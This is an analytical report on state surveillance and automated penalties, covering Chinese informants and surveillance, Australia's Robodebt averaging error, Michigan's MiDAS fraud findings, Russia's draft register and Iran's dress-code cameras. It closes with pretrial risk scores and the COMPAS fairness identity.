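Pei argues more broadly that Chinese surveillance relies mainly on labour and organisation, with technology supporting them. He bases this on national estimates pieced together from the yearbooks and police gazettes that local governments publish.

| Group in China | Pei's estimate |
|---|---|
| Uniformed police | About 2 million |
| Domestic secret police | 60,000 to 100,000 |
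| General informants | 9.8 to 15.4 million |
| People on the two watch lists | 7.3 to 12.7 million |

The secret police force is small for a dictatorship. In an essay on the security services, Pei calculates one agent for every 14,000 to 23,000 people, compared with one Stasi employee for every 165 people in East Germany. The force manages by directing ordinary police stations, which do the routine watching. Universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees do other parts of the work. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. Watching everyone on the lists this way would take at least 36 million people, so the authorities must reserve it for a few.

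Informants can report what a camera cannot see. In 2008, they warned police in Miyi, a county in Sichuan province, that schoolteachers were trying to organise a strike. Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that only about 3% of the information from general informants concerns "enemy intelligence", such as the activities of a dissident, and the rest describes what is going on in society. He also thinks technology is easier to evade than informants, since a mask can defeat a camera and aluminium foil can block a phone's signal, but people don't know which of their colleagues is an informant.

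Weber agrees with Pei that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door, and notes that police officers still inspect internet cafés and check on dissidents in person. But he argues that cameras give Beijing information that local officials cannot soften before it arrives. In his view, China stands out for the technology it produces rather than the size of its security staff. In *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, he points out that East Germany had one agent for every 6.5 citizens, counting regular informers and part-time spies, whereas China a decade ago had about one uniformed police officer for every 700 people.

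That comparison counts informants for East Germany but not for China. With Pei's estimate included, China has roughly one informant for every 90 to 140 people, still far fewer relative to its population than East Germany had. This would fit both Weber's view that machines now do part of the work and Pei's view that the party organises people more efficiently, and the ratios alone cannot distinguish between the two.

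The evidence on each side is also lopsided. Yearbooks record the work of officials and informants, and some of Pei's local figures date from the 1990s and 2000s, long before language models. Research on the technology relies heavily on purchase records, which, as Pei points out, list the equipment but don't show how it works in use. The aftermath of the 2022 protests gives some support to both men. Ryan and colleagues report that the authorities traced even protesters who had covered their faces and had no contact with the police. Masks didn't prevent this because the surveillance system also included phone trackers and biometric databases, but officials still went to the protesters' homes to warn them.

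## Fines, benefit cuts and debts issued without an official's decision

Money penalties are among the easiest sanctions to automate because the state can send a fine by post and often collect it without meeting the person. Visiting protesters at home, by contrast, takes officials time on every visit. A money penalty starts with a recorded event, such as a speeding car, or with two sets of records that disagree. The process then runs much like the speeding fine described earlier, from a notice with a deadline to a surcharge and a deduction.

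The deadline shifts the burden of proof from the agency to the recipient. An official who suspects a mistake would normally look for evidence before demanding money. When the notice is automated, the recipient has to provide the evidence, and the agency treats a failure to reply as a reason to charge them.

### Speed cameras

Authorities have used speed cameras to issue fines without an official's decision for decades. Home Office statistics for the early 2020s show more than two million speeding offences a year in England and Wales, and cameras detected well over 90% of them. The Dutch collection agency, the CJIB, sends out around eight million traffic fines a year, most of them for speeding, in a country of about 18 million people.

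A traffic camera identifies a car, so the law has to provide a way to link the car to a person. In England and Wales, police leave this to the registered keeper, who is sent a notice and has 28 days to say who was driving. Failing to answer is a separate offence and usually brings more penalty points than speeding does. Under Dutch law, the driver doesn't have to be identified for most minor violations, because the keeper has to pay the fine regardless of who was driving, with exceptions for cases such as theft. Motorists challenged both arrangements at the European Court of Human Rights, but lost the Dutch case in 2004 and the British one in 2007.

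Surcharges are easy to automate because they depend only on dates. In the 2010s and early 2020s, a Dutch fine of €100 rose to €150 after one missed deadline and to €300 after a second.

Speed-camera fines are sometimes wrong, but the cameras measure speed, which is what the law limits. Programs that look for overpaid benefits often use records of something slightly different from what determines entitlement under the law.

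### Robodebt and the averaging error

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from people who had received social security. A Royal Commission investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the Commission's findings.

Benefit recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office had records of what employers had paid them over a year. The Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of records for some time. Its staff used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, checking the file, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department set out to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years with as little staff involvement as possible. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week.

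The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the program calculated debts. The program spread a person's annual pay evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. It then asked the person to explain any difference. If the person gave no explanation, or gave one that did not satisfy the department, they received a demand for repayment.

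Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13, and claims the benefit only while she is out of work. Her annual pay is A$26,000, so the program assumes that she earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight for someone with no income and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

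| Per fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | Out of work (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings the program assumes | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | A$150 | A$150 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the program calculates a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,435.

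Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same pay every fortnight. It would also have worked here if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, because A$26,000 over 13 fortnights is A$2,000 a fortnight. But employers only had to state the tax year. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the Commission, wrote for Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

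Replying to the notice could make things worse. The notice showed the employer's name and the total pay, and many people confirmed both because they were correct. Nobody warned them that the program would then spread the total over the year. To dispute the result, they needed payslips from up to five years earlier, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some of the employers had closed.

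Many others never replied. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, and the department sent notices to former recipients at the last address it had for them. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would use the online system. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on income averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

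### What the officials knew

Software faults also deleted some income that people had declared, and counted some earnings twice when two versions of an employer's name did not match. But the averaging was intentional. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised that it might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

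In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that proposal, and that in 2017 another had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It did not refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions from its investigation could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

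Several people inside the government objected while the scheme was running. In February 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, emailed the head of the department to say that it was in effect stealing from its customers. The head passed the email on without reading all of it or showing it to the department's lawyers, according to The Northern Daily Leader. Taylor was one of several public servants who told the Commission that nobody had taken their concerns seriously, The Canberra Times reported. That year a director at the tax office also asked the department to "cease and desist" from using the tax office's data until it could give assurances about that use. The department refused, according to InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022).

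Under the old process, an officer who thought a debt was wrong could have declined to raise it. The automated process raised debts without her agreement, so a manager could ignore her emailed objection. Robodebt still used a lot of labour, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

Outside checks also failed for a long time. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system produced accurate debts from the available information, and ministers used his report to answer critics. The consultancy PwC had almost finished a report finding that a significant percentage of the debts were inaccurate. The Commission concluded that the department head decided PwC should not deliver it, the Northern Daily Leader reports. In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks told a conference of administrative lawyers that averaging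 was unlawful, and a summary of his talk reached the department head, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The Royal Commission found that the department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same problem could not use them. In 2019 a woman named Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court, and the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also asked the Solicitor-General for advice, and in September he said that averaged pay could not prove a debt without further evidence. The minister announced the end of debts based solely on averaging in November 2019, nearly three years after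 newspapers began publishing many accounts of wrong debts and of a young man's suicide.

### What Robodebt cost

*Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission's totals differ slightly. It reports that the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

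In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a separate compensation settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The class action's lawyers later appealed it. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that the court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, and that the lawyers expect to make the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered for a share.

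The government had expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the minister quotes the Commission's estimate that setting up, running and dismantling the scheme cost A$971 million. After estimated savings, the net cost was A$565 million before the 2026 settlement.

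### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency automated a more serious decision by using a program called MiDAS to find people guilty of fraud as well as to calculate what they owed. The agency gave claimants ten days to answer a questionnaire, often through online accounts they no longer used. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the agency billed people for about five times their original benefits. Someone who had received $2,000 would owe that amount and a 400% fine of $8,000, plus interest.

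MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The often-quoted 93% error rate is the share of these reviewed fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of all claims the program misjudged. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake.

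The 93% error rate applied to cases the computer had handled alone (Associated Press, 2017). Staff had played some part in another 28,000 cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The error rate was therefore about half as high when staff were involved, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

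One reason staff did not do better is that they relied on a bad rule. In 72% of the cases overturned in this group, the agency had averaged claimants' wages over a whole quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. Robodebt made the same error over a longer period. In the review, the agency now had to prove its case, so it dropped such cases unless the employer could supply wages week by week. Employers often didn't, and those cases were overturned without any change in the evidence.

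Bad data caused other errors. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a fault in importing records that often left MiDAS without information it needed for a decision. Lawsuits also alleged that the program treated people as having resigned if their employer said so, even when the employer had laid them off. Officials chose to let MiDAS issue findings under these conditions without a person checking them.

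The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Congressman Sander Levin then pressed for a review, and that the state moved the head of the agency to another job in January 2017. About 40,000 people were wrongly accused, and the people affected waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to a University of Michigan (2024) explainer.

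### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software had a smaller role and officials did more of the harm. The tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and reclaimed it if they turned out not to qualify. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud and gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. These count as assisted decisions in this report because staff examined the applications with the highest scores, though the model did not show them the reasons for a score.

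Officials then decided to stop payments and demand records going back years. If a parent could not show that she had paid a small part of the childcare bill herself, they often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros. They also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. In the best-known case, in 2014, an anti-fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they all used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, a decision that did not require a risk model.

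Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court upheld the practice of reclaiming everything. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, had warned in 2017 that the authority was acting unlawfully towards the Eindhoven families and should compensate them, but her managers did not follow her advice. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws brought the affair to public attention. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state later recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

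The Dutch case is therefore weak evidence about automatic decisions, though critics often cite it as an example of them. It resembles Robodebt in placing the burden of proof on benefit recipients. In both countries the state demanded old paperwork from people on modest incomes and treated a gap in it as a debt.

### British bank checks and deductions

Britain is extending automated checks on benefit claims through the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, which became law in December 2025. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Factsheet*, the department can already check earnings against tax records, but relies on claimants to report their savings and time abroad. The Act will let it require banks to search their records for accounts that suggest a claimant may be breaking the rules.

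Flanagan explains in *Can the DWP really check your bank account?* that the checks will involve the 15 biggest banks and three benefits. A bank might report, for example, that a claimant has more than the £16,000 in savings the rules allow. The department says it will not decide anyone's entitlement on a bank's report alone. This safeguard is important because a high balance, like a Robodebt discrepancy, does not prove an overpayment. Some of the money may be compensation that the rules exclude.

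But people can lose money before an official decides anything. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG, 2025) warns that the checks will lead to more investigations of families who have done nothing wrong, and that suspending benefits during an investigation can leave them destitute. Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that the checks cover people nobody suspects and undermine the presumption of innocence.

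The Act's recovery powers are further along than the bank checks, which have not started. In June 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions announced in *Driving bans for those who refuse to repay benefit debts* that it could take money from a debtor's bank account without a court order, with enforcement to begin gradually from October. It can take a lump sum or regular instalments, and has described the power as a last resort, for use only after repeated attempts to agree a repayment plan.

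In Britain, the tax authority, the child maintenance service and some councils can already take money from bank accounts, according to a UK government policy paper. The Act also gives this power to the Public Sector Fraud Authority, which pursues fraud against other parts of government. When that body issues an order, the bank must keep the account open and, if the order is for a lump sum, stop the balance from falling below the amount owed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

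Nothing so far indicates that British officials will calculate debts as carelessly as Robodebt did. Contacting debtors is the riskier part. The department is writing to former benefit recipients to tell them to get in touch before enforcement starts, and Robodebt letters often failed to reach such people. If a British debt is wrong and the letter goes to an old address, the debtor may learn of it only after the money has been taken, without a judge having looked at the case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia generally suspend recovery while a person disputes a debt, publish the rules its programs apply and give people a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed. These measures would help only people who know about the debt.

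### When someone does not pay

How much human work collection takes depends on where the debtor's money is.

| Where the money is | Who hands it over | Human work in each case |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit still in payment | The agency that pays it | Can be none |
| A tax refund | The tax office | Can be none |
| Wages | The employer | A payroll entry |
| A bank account | The bank | Little, once an agency has issued the order |
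| Cash or goods | A bailiff | A visit |

Robodebt took money from current benefits and tax refunds, and used private debt collectors to pursue people who did not respond. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions had few ways to collect from people who were neither on benefits nor in a job with regular payroll deductions. The new orders let it take money from their bank accounts, with fewer court cases and visits. It depends more on banks and employers, which must by law make the deductions and whose staff may never learn what the debt was for.

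Other parts of the process still need people. The British government's wider plan for fraud, error and debt includes up to 3,000 extra staff. Taking away a debtor's driving licence requires a court, and a minister told the UK Parliament in September that no one had yet been banned from driving under the Act (*Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

A deduction order collects nothing from an empty account, and someone who works for cash may have no wages on record. The state can then write off the debt, wait, or send someone. In the Netherlands, the collection agency can ask a judge for permission to detain a driver who has not paid a traffic fine. The National Ombudsman criticised this practice in 2015 because some of the people detained could not pay. A camera and a program may have issued the fine, but a judge has to approve the detention and police officers have to take the driver to a cell.

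## Penalties carried out by blocking travel, documents and services

If the state controls who can buy a train ticket, it can penalise a debtor with an empty bank account by stopping him from travelling, without sending anyone to his house. Governments have used such access restrictions against debtors, people exposed to covid, men avoiding the draft and women who don't cover their hair.

These penalties work where people have to identify themselves to use a service. An official or a program enters a person's identity number in a register that ticket sellers, licensing offices and border posts can check. When the person next tries to use one of these services, the software finds the number and blocks the request, so nobody has to search for the person.

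Blocking people's travel electronically takes much less labour than watching them in person. If Chinese authorities assign five people to watch each important target, keeping 1,000 targets away from the capital takes 5,000 watchers. Blocking their train tickets takes 1,000 database entries, and extending the block to 100,000 people needs few extra staff.

### China's list of court defaulters

In 2013, China's Supreme People's Court set up a public list of "dishonest" judgment defaulters, people who have lost a court case, usually over money, and have not done what the court ordered. If a judge finds that a debtor can pay but won't, or is hiding property, the court adds the debtor to the list. A ban then automatically stops the debtor from buying plane tickets or seats on the fastest trains, though slower trains are still allowed. The judge lists people for unpaid judgments, without using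 a score, although foreign reports often describe the list as part of a national "social credit score".

China's public credit information centre reported that by the end of 2018 the restrictions had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 5.5 million attempts to buy train tickets, and that 3.5 million people and companies had paid what they owed. One person can account for many of the blocked attempts, and some debtors would have paid anyway. The list still held more than eight million people in late 2023, so many debtors either have no money or can tolerate the restrictions.

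The ban affects a businessman who flies every week far more than a farmer who never flies. Chinese media have also described debtors who got around it by booking flights with a passport number when the court had listed only their identity card. Courts then had to collect passport numbers as well.

### The health code and the Henan depositors

In 2020, China introduced a health code that could restrict almost anyone's movements. Phone apps gave each user a green, yellow or red code based on their travel, contacts and test results. People had to show the code at shops, stations and housing estates, and a red code usually meant quarantine. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that some people received red codes without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

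A guard at the entrance usually had to look at the phone, and some people got past with a screenshot of an old green code. But the guard saw only the colour of a code and could not tell why it was that colour.

Officials in Henan province took advantage of this. Several rural banks there had frozen deposits in April 2022. In June, customers travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money and found that their codes had turned red. A city inquiry counted 1,317 depositors with red codes. Of these, 871 had never come to Zhengzhou and had only scanned a copy of one of the city's entry codes. The inquiry held two officials responsible for the decision and three others for carrying it out.

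Five officials could therefore restrict more than a thousand people. A guard who turns away someone with a red code believes he is stopping an infection, so he is less likely to object than a police officer who is ordered to detain a bank's angry customers and knows what he is doing.

Officials in Henan picked out the depositors deliberately, so they were not false positives, and a more accurate program would not have protected them. Anastasopoulos and Lian nevertheless present the case as a failure of threshold-based control. It better supports another of their arguments, that fear of a system can turn to anger once people see how arbitrary it is. The red codes caused a national scandal. On 10 July, hundreds of depositors gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch anyway, and men in plain clothes dragged many of them away. The authorities soon began repaying the smaller deposits.

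### Russia's draft register

Russian officials once had to deliver draft summonses in person, which made the draft easy to avoid, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System* (2025). During the 2022 mobilisation, a man who stayed in Russia and ignored his summons risked at most a 3,000-rouble fine, according to Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as 'nonsense'* (2026). The government has since raised the maximum fine tenfold. A law of April 2023 also introduced restrictions to make men report to the draft office themselves.

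The electronic register behind these restrictions went into full operation in May 2025. It holds information on each man, including his address, job, education, and tax, medical and court records, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Tightens Border Controls on Draft-Age Men With Expanded FSB Powers* (2025). Meduza's *Russia has shifted to a year-round conscription system* (2026) reports that a conscript may not leave the country once a summons appears in the register, even if the summons is only for updating his details. If he hasn't reported 20 days after the date on the summons, six more restrictions can follow.

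The register's software drafts the decision on these further restrictions. The decision takes effect once the military commissar, who heads the draft office, signs it electronically, according to Klerk.ru's *Военкоматы стали чаще вводить ограничения за неявку по электронным повесткам* (2026). In law, this puts the decision at the approved level, but nobody outside the draft offices knows how carefully commissars read what they sign.

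At first, the register had little effect. In September 2025, border guards stopped a 28-year-old man a few days after he received a summons. iStories' *Russia Implements First Travel Ban Due to Military Register* (2025) describes this as the first such case. But that December, the lawyer Artyom Klyga said most men with a summons could still leave the country without trouble. One man who had received notice of restrictions was still taking out loans, according to Meduza's *Russia's conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025).

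The first known package of further restrictions was reported in March 2026. A conscript in Kaliningrad had ignored an electronic summons the previous November, and 20 days after the date on the summons the register produced a decision imposing five of the six restrictions. The campaigners who received the document warned that an entry in the register did not prove that the tax service, the land registry or the traffic police would act on it, as Meduza's *В России начали накладывать «пакетные» ограничения на призывников через реестр повесток* (2026) reports. Later that month, lawyers began hearing more often from men who could not get a driving licence or complete a property transfer.

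| Restriction | When it starts | Evidence that it worked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Russia | When the summons appears | Regular refusals at the border, but many men got out |
| Driving | 20 days after a missed date | Complaints of refused licences from March |
| Registering property | 20 days after a missed date | Complaints of blocked transfers from March |
| Registering a vehicle | 20 days after a missed date | In the Kaliningrad decision; enforcement unconfirmed |
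| Registering as a sole trader or self-employed (two restrictions) | 20 days after a missed date | In the Kaliningrad decision; enforcement unconfirmed |
| Taking out a loan | 20 days after a missed date | Not in the Kaliningrad decision; banks not connected in March |

The best figures on the travel ban come from a group that helps men avoid the draft. Between 18 and 31 August, it heard from 73 conscripts who had tried to leave Russia; 50 succeeded and 23 did not, according to The Moscow Times' *Призывники стали жаловаться на невозможность выехать из России* (2026). These figures don't show how often the ban fails, because at least one of the men who got out had no ban against him, and men who contact such a group are not a typical sample.

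Their accounts describe errors and delays in the register. One man checked it before flying from Moscow to Yerevan and found no ban, but border guards stopped him, and the ban appeared in the register a few minutes later. The draft office lifted another man's restrictions, but the guards' computers still showed them two days later. A third man crossed by land into Kazakhstan although the register listed a ban against him. Klerk.ru reports that in November a reservist received notice of restrictions that nobody had decided to impose, and that his driving licence remained valid.

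Insiders may also be able to remove people from the register. Hackers who broke into the register's developer found a way to quietly delete men's records and cancel their summonses, according to an iStories investigation summarised by Meduza. It is not known whom the military wanted to protect this way.

The state has kept extending the system. EUAA's *Electronic military register*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency, says border officials now automatically send draft offices data on people entering the country. Men who live abroad therefore risk being unable to leave after a visit, as happened to one conscript who had lived in Indonesia for several years and came back for two weeks. Meduza's *Russian men of draft age could be denied passports for foreign travel* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Interior Ministry was considering whether to reject foreign-travel passport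 applications from draft-age men without a military ID. On the morning of 30 November, a rights group received dozens of complaints about new restrictions. Some came from men who had missed their dates as early as January, so draft offices may have been working through a backlog.

Rights groups say that some notaries, who work outside the government, have refused to certify powers of attorney in Moscow and the Samara region for men who want someone else to represent them at the draft office. Meduza's *Some Russian notaries won't certify powers of attorney for draft-age men* (2026) reports that these notaries first want proof that the man has no summons pending. The law does not list refusal of notarial services among its restrictions, but such refusals make the listed restrictions harder to challenge.

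The register can keep a man in Russia and make his life there difficult, but police still have to physically take him to a barracks. In October, they seized about 50 young men in the metro, near their homes and in public offices in Moscow and St Petersburg, according to rights groups that consider the detentions illegal. Radio Svoboda's *Схватили в метро и увезли* reports that officers took the men to draft offices.

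### Iran's dress-code cameras

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In April 2023, the police announced that they would use cameras to enforce this, partly so that officers would not have to confront women in the street. Enforcement against women in cars works much like speeding enforcement, except that the car's owner first receives only a warning by text message. After a repeat offence, police can text the owner an order to keep the car off the road, and they can impound it.

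Detection is only partly automatic. A United Nations fact-finding mission described in 2025 how police and approved members of the public could report a car's plate, location and time through a phone app called Nazer. The penalty falls on the car's owner whether the detection is automatic or manual.

In June 2023, a police spokesman said his force had sent almost a million warnings and 133,174 orders to keep cars off the road, and had seized 2,000 cars, about one for every 500 warnings. Some women probably covered their hair after the first warning, and the police may also have lacked the officers and parking space to seize many more cars. The figures don't show which did more to limit seizures.

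The warnings seem to have had limited effect. By 2025, many women in Tehran went out bareheaded, and Anastasopoulos and Lian judge that the cameras were failing to stop them even before the uprising of January 2026. Impounding cars also does not affect women who walk or take the metro.

### Who can still let people through

These systems differ in how much they depend on the person who turns someone away.

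| Restriction | Who decides | Who or what turns the person away |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese defaulter list | A judge | Booking software |
| Chinese health code | Software; officials in the Henan case | Usually a guard at the door |
| Russian travel ban | Software and a commissar | A border guard |
| Iranian car seizure | Police | Police officers |

Unlike booking software, a person at a counter might make an exception for a customer out of sympathy. In November 2022, a bank manager in Iran's Qom province served a woman who was not wearing a headscarf, and the governor dismissed him. The man who crossed into Kazakhstan may have met a lenient border guard, or one whose computer did not show the ban.

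Lenovo's system for Chinese cities could leave fewer people able to make such exceptions. According to Weber, one coordinating program directs others that run services such as transport and commerce, and these programs exchange data on traffic, sales and passenger numbers. Public-security programs would work with them to carry out tasks. Earlier city platforms mostly made suggestions, and someone then had to pass instructions to each department.

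Weber also expects restrictions to become more precise. Police could use such software to cancel a dissident's travel bookings, or to stop her from paying for transport through WeChat while still letting her buy food. These narrow bans may cause less anger than a red code that confines someone to her home.

In Weber's hypothetical scenario, a police officer only has to tell the system to prevent a repeat of a protest. The software then bars the protesters from public transport, keeps their cars within set limits, and messages their friends and relatives to discourage contact. It also assigns the protesters community service and daily sessions with a program that questions and indoctrinates them. Officials step in only if something unusual happens.

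Weber gives no example of Lenovo's system restricting a real person, and his account of it is based on Chinese reports of the launch. Even in the scenario, a protester who refuses community service faces only longer or harsher restrictions.

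## Risk scores in policing, bail and sentencing

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to miss a court hearing or commit another offence, or how likely a street is to have a burglary. Russia's register, by contrast, restricts men who have already missed a date at the draft office. American judges see risk scores when they decide whether to release someone before trial and, in some states, when they pass sentence. Police have used them to choose where to patrol and whom to visit. The events these tools predict, unlike political protests, are common enough for researchers to check the predictions.

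A risk score doesn't restrain anyone by itself. Nearly all these tools formally work at the assisted level, where a program advises and a person decides. But if judges and officers almost always follow the score, the program is in effect making the decision.

### From past records to a recommendation

Developers build a risk score from the records of past defendants whose later behaviour is known. They fit a statistical model, often a logistic regression, to estimate how much each fact about a person raises or lowers the odds of a missed hearing or a new arrest. They can then round the results into a table of points. For a new defendant, court staff look up the facts, add the points and convert the total into a risk band. Another rule turns the band into a recommendation, which the judge can follow or ignore.

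Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) before trial. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe its three outputs: a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new offence, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. The PSA uses the defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. The points for missing court are published and can be added up by hand.

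| Fact in the record | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge was pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 |
| Two or more missed hearings in the past two years | 4 |
| A missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 |

A man with a pending charge, an old conviction and one missed hearing last year has four points, which puts him in band 4 of 6. The recommendation also depends on how much risk the local authorities will tolerate and what resources they have, so two counties can give him the same score but different recommendations.

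COMPAS, a commercial product that some courts use in sentencing, gives each person a score from 1 to 10. Its maker, Equivant, publishes little about the calculation, so defendants cannot check it as they could the PSA. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS but said the score must not determine the sentence. COMPAS predicts behaviour but, unlike some Chinese court software, does not propose a prison term.

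Neither tool is advanced by current standards. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on bail, sentencing and parole, and conclude that most risk tools in use are older statistical models. They found only one working example of more complex machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. More complex models may not help much, because a criminal record contains only a few useful facts, compared with the thousands of measurements in a photograph.

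The predictions are better than chance but far from certain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found areas under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to offend had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. At 0.7, a tool ranks three in ten such pairs the wrong way round.

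### Why false positive rates differ between groups

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have had a high-risk score. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true of the same tool, using an identity with four terms:

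- p, the base rate: the share of a group that reoffends
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of those who do not reoffend whom the tool labels high-risk
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of those who do reoffend whom the tool labels low-risk
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of those labelled high-risk who reoffend

The identity is

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

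It follows from counting the people in a group of N, of whom pN reoffend. The tool correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) people high-risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, and multiplying this ratio by the number of correct labels gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people each, and half of the first group reoffend but only 30% of the second. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags as high risk reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and the tool fails to flag 30% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.3).

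| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone labelled high-risk | 583 | 350 |
| Labelled high-risk but do not reoffend | 233 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

A high-risk label is correct 60% of the time in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in both. But people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get the label if they are in the first group. If the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool makes mistakes, its positive predictive value (the share of high-risk labels that are correct), false negative rate and false positive rate cannot all be equal across the groups. The developers could lower the first group's false positive rate by raising its threshold, but a high-risk label would then indicate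 a different chance of reoffending in each group.

The Broward figures fit this pattern. Chouldechova gives false positive rates of 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, with base rates of 51% and 39%. The false negative rates were 28% and 48%. Putting these numbers into the identity gives similar PPVs of about 62% and 59%.

Unequal false positive rates alone therefore don't prove that a tool treats two groups differently. But the identity doesn't show that COMPAS is unbiased either, because it takes the base rates as given. Researchers usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, which also depend on where police look. Suppose 60% of each group in the table commit another offence, but police catch five-sixths of the offenders in one group and half of those in the other. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 30%, as in the example, although both groups reoffend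 at the same rate. A tool could predict those arrests equally well for both groups, and its scores could still reflect the difference in policing. Missed court dates are a better measure in this respect, because the court records them whether or not police were watching.

The identity also allows a better tool to lower both false positive rates. If the PPV in the example were 0.9, they would be 7.8% and 3.3%. The first would still be more than double the second, but far fewer people in either group would get the wrong label.

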